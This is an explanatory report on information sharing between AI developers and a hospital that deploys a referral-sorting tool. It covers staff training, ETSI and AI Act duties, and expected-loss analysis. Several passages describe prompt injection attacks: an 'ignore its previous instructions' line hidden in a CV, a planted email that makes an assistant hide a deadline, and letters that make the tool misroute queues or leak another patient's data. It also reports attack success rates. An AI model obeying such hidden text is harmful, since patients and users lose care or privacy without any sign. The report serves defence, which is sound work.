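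Only the hospital can supply what the last two steps need. It has the scanned faxes and local abbreviations, and it knows how long a misfiled patient would wait. It also has to decide how much time a nurse may spend on a doubtful letter, whether she may overrule the tool on her own, and whom she should ring on a Sunday. Agency staff who arrive for one shift will need a shorter version. When version 5 comes out, the developer has to supply new examples, because nurses trained on the old ones may look for faults that the tool no longer has.

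### Does training stop people from accepting wrong answers?

The main danger such a course addresses is over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, defines this as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. According to its review of earlier work, most remedies either prompt people to weigh the evidence for themselves or help them judge the system's reliability, for example by showing explanations or the model's level of certainty. Designers build most of these remedies into the interface. Experiments with training courses have had mixed results.

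The most encouraging evidence comes from a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, in which pupils also practised judging and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not, mostly aged 13 to 15, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a poor answer.

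Trained pupils accepted the weak prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for other pupils, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence for hospitals. The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and the researchers had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Accepting a weak prompt also differs from accepting a wrong answer. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than two days. Clerc and colleagues call for longer-term studies and describe existing school-based studies as often exploratory, small or lacking a comparison group.

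The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved with the chatbot. A form that asks nurses whether they feel confident about spotting errors would therefore be poor evidence that they can. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who had played the part of a language model being trained scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group, at 55.2 against 51.4. But they rated themselves no better at recognising when AI was trying to persuade them, or at resisting its influence. People can learn more about AI in general without gaining the particular skill their job requires.

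Professional knowledge helps people only somewhat when an AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI showed only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. When the AI showed only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

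In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so teaching them to ignore the model would have lost them that gain. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice that came with one. The wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

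On-screen explanations do not reliably stop biased AI recommendations from misleading staff. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

None of these experiments involved training employees on a system they use at work. A short course can probably change how people question an AI system, at least for a few days, but the evidence is too limited for a hospital to assume its own course will work. It would have to test its nurses after the course, and preferably again some months later.

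### Does training shift the blame onto staff?

Relying on training can shift blame onto staff for errors they had no practical way to catch. A hospital cannot rewrite the software, but it can send nurses on a course, and after that the next misfiled letter starts to look like their fault. Suppose the software marks every letter with the same green tick, however uncertain the result, and a nurse has 400 letters to clear in a shift. If she misses an error, the developer can point to its warning about doubtful letters and the hospital to its training records, even though neither gave her a way to tell which letters were doubtful or the time to read them all.

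The results for physicians give this objection some support. The same doctors resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. If a detail of presentation can matter that much, a developer should not treat a training course as a substitute for a better screen. The records that the Bundesnetzagentur recommends show that an employer made an effort, but not that a nurse could have caught the error.

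Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, even if it also trains its customers. A developer that could easily have made the system flag uncertain letters, but put a warning in a slide deck instead, would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. The deployer cannot leave all the responsibility to the nurse, because Article 26(2) requires it to give overseers authority and support as well as training.

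These protections have limits. The phrase "technically feasible" is open to interpretation, and many providers check their own compliance. For systems outside the high-risk category, ETSI only recommends that developers make outputs easy for people to assess. Staff will also need some training however good the design is. Nurses, for example, need to be told whom to call when the tool breaks down.

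Hospitals can settle part of the question by experiment. Before the tool goes live, the hospital could plant known errors in a test queue and have trained nurses work through it at their normal speed, with the usual interruptions. If the nurses miss most of the errors, the hospital should not count their checking as a safeguard in its assurance case, and has good grounds to ask the developer for a different screen.

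## What security guidance must the developer give, and what must the deployer pass on?

Under the ETSI standard, a developer must tell the deployer about any AI security threat the developer cannot resolve, and the deployer must warn the staff who use the system. The deployer must also give those staff clear guidance on the system, with the developer's help. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write instructions for use, but leaves a deployer such as a hospital to decide how to explain them to its nurses.

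### How a warning travels under the ETSI standard

The information comes from the developer's records. ETSI recommends that these cover the system's guardrails (rules that limit what it may do or produce), how long it keeps data and how often someone should review it, as well as its limitations and possible failures. Developers should also log changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with every task. They "can" show this log to deployers, but they don't have to. Suppose the referral tool's developer replaced the instruction "when in doubt, mark as urgent" with "mark as urgent only if the letter mentions a listed symptom". Some patients would wait longer, even though the model and the screen had not changed.

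If the developer shares its test findings, the hospital can use them to plan its own tests. For example, if the developer tested typed letters but not scanned faxes, the hospital knows to start with the faxes.

The developer must tell the deployer about any threat it identifies but cannot resolve. The deployer needs this warning for its threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system, how, and what they could reach. ETSI recommends that the warning describe the risk in detail, its possible effects and what people should do about it. Because the detail is only recommended, a developer could probably meet the requirement with a sentence such as "the product may be vulnerable to malicious inputs", which would be of very little use to the hospital.

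The hospital's own guidance must explain how to use, manage, integrate and configure the tool, as well as its limitations and possible failures. The hospital must also explain how the tool uses and stores data from the staff who use it, including, for example, whether the developer retrains the model on nurses' corrections. When a security update matters to the nurses, the hospital must tell them without being asked. ETSI also recommends that developers and deployers tell staff about prohibited uses. For example, nurses should know that they may not use a sorting tool to decide who gets an operation.

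A hospital that chooses a poorly documented model or component must record why it chose the product (for example, because no other supplier existed), assess the risk and add controls. It must then share that record with staff users in an accessible form. These duties give buyers a reason to ask for proper documents before they sign.

### What the AI Act requires in the instructions

The AI Act is more exact about what the provider of a high-risk system must write. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. They must include:

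- the system's intended purpose, and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cyber security that tests have shown and deployers can expect
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower those levels
- risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from normal use or foreseeable misuse
- the human oversight measures, including any that help people interpret the outputs
- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates.

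Where appropriate, the provider must also describe the input data the system needs and how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For the referral tool, the provider could report separate results for letters about children.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be designed to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act requires security measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, but they need not stop every attack. A provider that knows of a working attack must mention it in the instructions if it could affect the expected level of security.

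Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to present this information without misleading statements. A single accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead. If only one letter in fifty is urgent, the referral tool could miss half the urgent letters and still sort 99% of all letters correctly.

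| Information | ETSI standard | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations and failures | Developer should record them; deployer must tell staff users | Provider must describe them in the instructions |
| Test results | Developer should share its findings | Provider must state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and security |
| Threats with no fix | Developer must tell the deployer; deployer must tell staff users | Provider must state known circumstances that could reduce security |
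| Updates | Developer must announce security updates; deployer must inform staff users | Provider must describe maintenance, and any changes it planned at the first conformity assessment |

Until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, a hospital that wants instructions of this quality has to ask for them in its contract. It could copy the Article 13 list into the tender.

### Why developers cannot yet rule out prompt injection

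In a prompt injection attack, someone slips instructions into the text a language model reads, and the model follows them. This is the clearest current example of a threat that developers have to disclose because they cannot remove it. The attack is direct if the user types the instructions, and indirect if an outsider hides them in a document, email or web page that the system later processes.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applicants' CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The employer wanted the model to treat the CV as data, but the model treats the hidden text as an instruction.

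The article's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or mark outside text as data, but both methods only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks that a complete fix may never come, and advises that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

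Developers have nevertheless made the attacks harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) estimated a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two reports used different tests, so their figures are only loosely comparable, but the two OpenAI models faced the same attacks.

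*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

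In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contained hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack succeeded, the user received a tidy summary that didn't mention the deadline. A nurse could likewise see a neatly sorted queue with no sign that anyone had interfered with it.

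The contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker might lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker cannot adapt during the conversation. But some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so a hospital cannot count on avoiding the problem by switching to another company's model.

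More training against known attacks does not always help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, November 2026) reported research in which training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. One possible reason is that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. A supplier that says it trained its system on 100,000 attacks has not shown how many different ones the system can resist.

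### Writing the warning for the referral tool

Suppose version 4 of the referral tool can open patients' records to look for earlier diagnoses, and emails an acknowledgement to the surgery that sent each letter. Someone who wants an earlier appointment adds a line of white text to a letter, telling the tool to mark it as urgent. Someone else sends a fake letter telling the tool to include another patient's test results in the acknowledgement.

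The warning has to pass through three organisations. The company that makes the language model tells the tool's developer how often such attacks succeeded in its tests, in what settings, and with which safeguards switched on. The developer then has to test the complete tool, because the model's maker does not know that the tool can open records and send email. The developer might then send the hospital's security team the following notice, in which the figures are invented.

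> Version 4 may follow instructions hidden in a referral letter. We have reduced this risk but cannot remove it. In our tests, 6 of 300 such letters went to the wrong queue, and 2 made the tool put another patient's details in an email. We tested typed letters with the input filter on, but have not tested scanned faxes. Switch off access to patient records unless you need it. If you need it, let your booking system choose which record to open, never the language model. Use a fixed text for acknowledgements and send them only to surgeries in your own directory. Log each letter, the tool's answer, every record it opens and every attempt your systems refuse. Report suspected attacks to our security desk at any hour. We will send new test results with each version.

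The most useful part is the advice on permissions. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which apply however thoroughly an attacker has fooled the model. He quotes the rule that a model processing text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. A surgery that sends a letter cannot browse the hospital's records, so the tool should not be able to browse them while reading the letter. Under this rule, the tool can no longer use a patient's history to spot an urgent case, so the hospital has to decide whether better sorting is worth the risk.

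ETSI requires developers and deployers to grant a system only the permissions it needs, and to assess the risks of each. To do this for a chatbot, Sotiropoulos suggests listing every proposed connection and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm they could do to the organisation. The specialist should also consider connections used in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. For the referral tool, reading records and sending email are fairly safe separately, but together they give an attacker a way to get data out.

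The nurses do not need the test results or the settings. Their notice could be much shorter.

> Someone could hide text in a referral letter to trick the sorting tool. You may not be able to see it. Be suspicious if the queue does not fit what the doctor wrote, if a letter contains wording meant for a computer, or if the tool does anything other than sort letters. If any of these happens, sort the letter by hand and ring the IT desk on 4400. Keep the letter. Do not paste it into another AI tool, because the hidden text may work there too.

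Nurses can act on this notice, but it is a weak safeguard. A nurse working through the urgent queue will not see a letter that an attacker has sent to the routine queue, and nurses cannot see hidden text. The hospital should therefore restrict the permissions first and treat the nurses' alertness as an extra chance of catching an attack. It could also have someone read a random sample of the routine queue each week.

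After sending the notice, the hospital can check whether staff have read it and would act on it by adding a few harmless letters, some with a visible line addressed to the software, to its test with planted errors. It can record how many of these letters the nurses report and how long each report takes to reach someone who can switch the tool off. If nurses spot the letters but nobody rings to report them, the reporting arrangements are probably at fault. Sotiropoulos recommends a reporting form specific to the system and a dedicated channel for reports.

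### What developers' own documents tell a deployer

The main public source on a large model is usually its system card, a report in which the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards. System cards from 2026 contain detailed figures on prompt injection, but a deployer can easily misread them. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, come from an article about the model's system card on the technology news site VentureBeat.

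| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated test of indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside benchmark, safeguards on | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
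| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, safeguards on | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

The two GPT-6 Astra figures differ by a factor of 40, partly because of the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.21% and *n* at 15, that is about 3.1%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the attacks themselves, since the benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks selected from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. A hospital that saw only the first figure, which OpenAI presents as 99.79% resistance, would underestimate the chance that an attacker could succeed by sending 15 letters.

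The formula is a rough guide because attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, it would predict that an attack is almost certain to succeed within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Some tasks evidently resist attack however often people try. Deployers should ask for the measured rate after many attempts instead of calculating their own.

The setting matters even more. No attack on the Claude model succeeded in the restricted coding task, but most attackers succeeded when the same model operated a screen. OpenAI's 8.5% is an average over coding, screen operation and the use of software tools. None of these settings closely resembles a queue of referral letters, so the tool's developer still has to run its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's test figures for the earlier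 GPT-5.6 models measure success in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

A deployer must also find out which safeguards its own product includes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a result for one form may not hold for the other. Headline rankings are even less useful to a deployer. In the summary of its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. That may help a developer choose between models, but the hospital needs to know how often attacks on its own tool succeed.

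OpenAI's card includes one result that deployers can use more directly. The company tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, it reduced them only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). These tests involved accidents more than attacks, but they suggest that asking for approval reduces some risks and leaves others much as they were, so a hospital should not rely on it to protect patient data.

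System cards also change after publication. Between 9 and 29 September 2026, OpenAI made several changes to the Astra card, including a correction to the health results after it found a mistake in the test set-up. A hospital that saved the card on the day of release would have kept the wrong figures. A developer that builds on the model should therefore record the date of the card it used, check for changes and pass on any that affect its customers.

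Advice for ordinary users tends to be short. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon as a threat to its Atlas browser's AI agent, which reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025). The company advised users to give such agents specific instructions instead of broad access (Fortune, 2025). This is sensible, but a nurse cannot follow it if the hospital's administrator has already given the tool access to every record, so an employer has to turn such advice into settings before passing it on to staff.

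Before relying on any supplier's security figure, a deployer could ask these questions.

- Which version did you test, and with which safeguards on?
- What could the system read, and what could it do?
- How many attempts did each attacker have?
- Did the attackers write new attacks for this system, or reuse old ones?
- What did you leave untested?

A supplier that has done the tests should be able to answer within a day. If it cannot, the hospital has reason to doubt the quality of the documents.

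The answers also go out of date. Reflection, an AI company, notes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Gray Swan ran its contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Each round can turn up attacks that earlier tests did not include. A two-year-old test report for the referral tool would show only how it handled the attacks known at the time.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

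Developers have good reason to withhold details of a weakness, which may teach attackers how to exploit it, and details of the product, which may reveal trade secrets to competitors. These concerns apply to only some of the information a deployer needs.

An attacker learns almost nothing from the warning "this tool may follow instructions hidden in letters", because people have discussed prompt injection publicly since 2022. The exact wording of a working attack is far more dangerous to disclose, and the hospital rarely needs it, because it can restrict the tool's access to records without seeing the attack.

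A developer can reasonably stay silent about an ordinary software flaw for a few weeks while it prepares a patch, but silence is much harder to justify for prompt injection. There may never be a complete patch, so a developer that waited for one could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. Attackers can also discover what works through trial and error, with little effort, while a hospital that hasn't been warned has no particular reason to change its settings.

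The contest organisers shared information in stages. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. They gave the complete data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They publicly released the test software without most of the attacks, and offered to run the full benchmark on request. They did publish 95 attacks on Qwen, an openly available model, after checking that none worked on the closed models in the contest. That check was important because many of the strategies transferred from one model to another.

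A supplier could use similar stages for the referral tool. It could publish the general weakness and the recommended settings, give customers who sign a confidentiality agreement the attack success rates for each type of letter, and send the attacks themselves only to the model's maker and the security testers who need them. It could also release a fix for a particular attack before releasing the details.

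Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Most of what the hospital needs is about how the tool behaves, such as how often it fails and what it can access, and that reveals little about how the developer built it. But ETSI also recommends documenting the sources of training data and the guardrails, which a competitor might copy and an attacker might study. It also recommends that developers stop deployers from using the system's outputs to work out its non-public parts, so it does not expect deployers to see everything. If the developer will not show these records to the hospital, an independent tester could examine them in confidence and report the conclusions. Several small clinics could share the cost, although assurance firms report that their own clients also withhold information.

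If a confidentiality agreement forbids the hospital to repeat anything the developer tells it, the hospital cannot give its nurses the warnings that ETSI requires. The contract should therefore state which parts of a warning are secret and let the hospital pass on the rest: what can go wrong, what to look for and whom to call.

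## Why does the risk analysis need the deployer's account of what failure would cost?

Risk analysis means working out how a system can fail, how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. If a developer knows its system's error rate but not how badly each error would affect the customer, it cannot tell whether a rate of 2% is acceptable, or whether the system should raise more or fewer alarms.

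### Calculating the expected loss

The referral tool can make two kinds of error. In a miss, it sends an urgent letter to the routine queue. In a false alarm, it sends a routine letter to the urgent queue. The average loss to expect from these errors in a year is:

Expected yearly loss = *N*[*p*·*m*·*Cm* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*Cf*]

| Symbol | Meaning | Who can find it out |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Letters a year | Deployer |
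| *p* | Share of letters that are urgent | Deployer |
| *m* | Miss rate, as a share of urgent letters | Developer, by testing |
| *f* | False-alarm rate, as a share of routine letters | Developer, by testing |
| *Cm* | Average cost of a miss | Deployer |
| *Cf* | Average cost of a false alarm | Deployer |

*N* times *p* is the number of urgent letters in a year. Multiplying that by *m* gives the number of misses, and multiplying by *Cm* gives their total cost. The second half of the formula calculates the total cost of false alarms in the same way.

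Suppose the developer sells the same tool to a hospital and to the mailroom of a large company. Each receives 100,000 letters a year, of which 1% are urgent. The tool misses 2% of urgent letters and raises a false alarm on 5% of routine ones, so each year, each site has 20 missed urgent letters and 4,950 false alarms. In the mailroom, a miss costs £200 in late-payment charges and a false alarm costs £2 of a clerk's time. In the hospital, a miss costs £50,000 on average, counting harm to the patient, extra treatment and compensation, and a false alarm costs £40 because a specialist has to read the letter. These figures are invented, and the miss rate is higher than in earlier examples to keep the arithmetic simple.

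The developer can also change the balance between the two errors. The tool gives each letter a score and marks it as urgent if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more urgent letters but raises more false alarms.

| Setting | Mailroom's yearly loss | Hospital's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original: *m* = 2%, *f* = 5% | £4,000 + £9,900 = £13,900 | £1,000,000 + £198,000 = £1,198,000 |
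| Cautious: *m* = 0.5%, *f* = 15% | £1,000 + £29,700 = £30,700 | £250,000 + £594,000 = £844,000 |

At the original setting, the same software with the same error rates costs the hospital 86 times as much as the mailroom. The cautious setting more than doubles the mailroom's loss but saves the hospital £354,000 a year. A developer with only its own test results could not tell which setting was better.

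The cautious setting prevents 15 misses and causes 9,900 extra false alarms, so it is worth choosing if a miss costs more than 660 times as much as a false alarm. A miss costs 100 times as much in the mailroom and 1,250 times as much in the hospital, so the cautious setting is better only for the hospital. The hospital doesn't need an exact price for a miss. If a false alarm costs £40, it only needs to know that a miss costs more than £26,400. But if only 0.5% of the hospital's letters were urgent, a miss would have to cost about 1,330 times as much as a false alarm to justify the cautious setting, and the original setting would be slightly better.

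The consequences of failure also affect how much testing the developer should do. If the tool misses none of 150 urgent letters in a test, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 2%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.5%, the developer needs to test about 600 urgent letters without a miss. A developer that had only mailrooms in mind would have little reason to pay for the larger test.

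In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives two more examples. If nobody controls what goes into a system and a wrong output could be catastrophic, the developer could train the model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to fool. The more harm a wrong label could do, the more carefully developers should vet the people who label the training data. Developers have to make both decisions long before a hospital installs the product.

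### Where the formula can mislead

The developer's error rates may not hold at the hospital. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the reliability of software depends on how people use it. Their estimates therefore include an "operational profile", which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

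Suppose the tool misses 1% of urgent typed letters and 6% of urgent scanned faxes. If 20% of the urgent letters in the developer's test were faxes and the rest were typed, the tool would miss 2% of them. At a hospital where 60% of urgent letters are faxes, it would miss 4%. The hospital's expected loss on the original setting would rise from £1,198,000 to £2,198,000, even though the software had not changed. To predict this, the hospital needs separate miss rates for typed letters and faxes, and a count of how many of each it receives.

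A hospital's rules can also affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of models that predict which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with the demand for beds.

The formula also assigns the same cost to every false alarm. On the cautious setting, only one in 16 letters in the hospital's urgent queue would really be urgent, compared with one in six on the original setting. Specialists might read more hastily, and urgent patients might wait behind routine ones. If this crowding raised the average cost of a false alarm from £40 to £64, the cautious setting would lose its advantage.

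The same average cost can result from very different outcomes. An average of £50,000 per miss could mean that all 20 patients suffer a moderate setback, or that 19 come to no harm and one dies. Many people would consider the death much worse. The misses could also fall mainly on one group, such as patients whose doctors write in poor English.

Some harms are very hard to price. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, classes public trust, staff morale, fairness and loss of privacy as non-quantifiable. It advises teams to agree an impact score for such harms with experts and the people concerned. The hospital could also set separate limits, for example that the tool must not miss children's letters more often than adults'. Some of these harms also belong in the impact assessments the law requires for certain systems.

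A miss rate does not account for attackers, because it is an average over letters that arrive by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the letter and the moment. Someone who wants another patient's referral to be overlooked could act just before a long weekend, when nobody will read the routine queue for days. The hospital cannot estimate how likely such an attack is by testing ordinary letters.

For such cases, the NCSC recommends asking what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since the model cannot be relied on to report it. Suppose an attack makes the tool miss half of all urgent letters for a week. The hospital receives about 19 urgent letters a week, so it would lose roughly £480,000, nearly half its usual annual loss from missed letters. That figure would help the hospital decide how much to spend on a daily check.

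Changing the threshold can also change the attacks a system faces. ETSI requires security risks to be reassessed whenever a setting changes. Its guide to implementing the standard (ETSI, 2025) gives the example of a fraud detector that attackers may try to evade after its alarm threshold changes. With the referral tool on its cautious setting, a patient could reach the urgent queue with less deception, but an attacker would find it harder to keep someone else's urgent letter out.

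### How established practice handles missing consequences

Developers in other fields have long sold products without knowing what a failure would cost each customer. They deal with this in several ways.

**Security scores.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, divides the scoring between vendor and customer in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The company that maintains the software, or someone acting for it, supplies the "Base" metrics, which describe the flaw itself. Only the customer has the "Environmental" information about its own use of the software, and FIRST advises customers to add it. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the vendor's score assumes a reasonable worst case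 in which the customer has no protective measures.

Suppose a flaw in the referral tool lets an outsider reorder the queue. The developer would publish one Base score for all its customers. The hospital could then raise the score because a wrong order could harm patients, and the mailroom could lower it. Even the adjusted score doesn't measure expected loss, because FIRST leaves customers to consider factors such as lost money and danger to life separately.

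The weakness of this approach is that the customer's part is optional, as *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) explains, and many customers seem to skip it. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018) describes the Base metrics as by far the most commonly used. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that, after version 4.0 came out, an adviser to the US government's vulnerability database complained that organisations still tended to rely on them alone, though this was his expert impression rather than a measurement. If trained security staff often leave the vendor's score unchanged, a busy hospital manager may well do the same with a developer's default threshold.

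Car part suppliers had a similar problem when car makers adopted ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They often did not know how their parts would be used in the finished vehicle, according to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*. The standard therefore allows a "safety element out of context", a part that the supplier designs for assumed uses, which it writes down. Renesas, a chip maker, develops most of its safety products this way.

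Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes what the supplier has to assume, including the hazards, the physical environment and the safety mechanisms in the rest of the vehicle. The supplier states these assumptions in a safety manual, and the customer has to check them. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the safety manual for its car chips, requires the company that builds the chip into a system to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

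The developer of the referral tool could write a similar assumption: "Someone reads every routine letter within five working days, so a miss delays the patient by a week at most." This would give hospitals useful information about the consequences of a miss without the developer having to judge how serious they are. A hospital with a four-month backlog would see that it needed another safeguard or should not use the tool.

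But suppliers can list only the assumptions they think of. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that safety standards do not explain why following their steps should produce a complete list. Suppliers and deployers therefore both need to examine the assumptions, for example in a joint assurance case.

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, starts with the whole system instead of the model. Before developers can use it, they need the system's safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable, from experts in the field or from regulations. They then turn these into requirements for the model. In cancer screening, for example, they might specify how many cancers the model must find and how many false alarms it may raise, taking account of how well human experts perform and how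 closely clinicians check the results.

Suppose the hospital decides to accept at most eight missed urgent letters a year that nobody corrects in time. With 1,000 urgent letters a year and no human check, the tool's miss rate could be no higher than 0.8%. If nurses caught half the misses in time, the limit would be 1.6%. The original setting, at 2%, exceeds both limits, while the cautious setting meets both. The hospital should use the higher limit only if its test with planted errors supports the assumption that nurses catch half the misses in time.

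Hawkins and colleagues assume that the system's safety requirements are correct, and the safety case for the wider system has to support that assumption. If the hospital mistakenly set its limit at 80 uncorrected misses instead of eight, the developer could follow AMLAS perfectly and still deliver a dangerous tool.

AMLAS is probably the best of these approaches for a tool built for one hospital, because the hospital's needs shape the design from the start. A developer that sells to hundreds of hospitals cannot start afresh for each one, so it would do better to publish its assumptions and offer several settings. AMLAS also focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it fits a purpose-built letter sorter better than a general-purpose language model.

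### How a deployer can estimate what failure would cost

Many organisations start with a severity scale. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* asks teams to score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores.

| Impact level | Financial loss | Delay in access to a service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2. Minor | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours |
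| 3. Moderate | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 4. Major | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

A scale makes it easier for people with different backgrounds to compare risks, but it loses a lot of detail. The mailroom's yearly loss is "minor" on both settings of the tool, even though it is more than twice as large on one as on the other. A single miss at the hospital costs £50,000, which is on the border between minor and moderate, but a three-week wait for the patient counts as catastrophic. When a risk has several outcomes, the government advises weighting them or using the highest score. The hospital would also need its own bands for delay, because almost every routine patient waits longer than a day.

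Multiplying the scores can also mislead. A 4% chance of losing £1.1 million (1 × 5) and a 90% chance of losing £9,000 (5 × 1) both score 5, but the expected losses are £44,000 and £8,100. A hospital can use the scores to decide which risks to discuss first, but should use the formula to choose a threshold when it has the figures.

The hospital can hold a structured workshop to find out what could happen after an error. Dong and colleagues use an extended form of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a long-established method for finding hazards systematically. In a typical HAZOP, a team goes through a process and applies guide words to each step. The discussion of the step "the tool puts the letter in a queue" might go as follows.

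- "No": the letter appears in neither queue. Who would notice, and when?
- "Late": an urgent letter reaches the queue on Friday evening. Does anyone read it before Monday?
- "Other than": a letter about a baby goes to an adult clinic. Does the clinic forward it or send it back?

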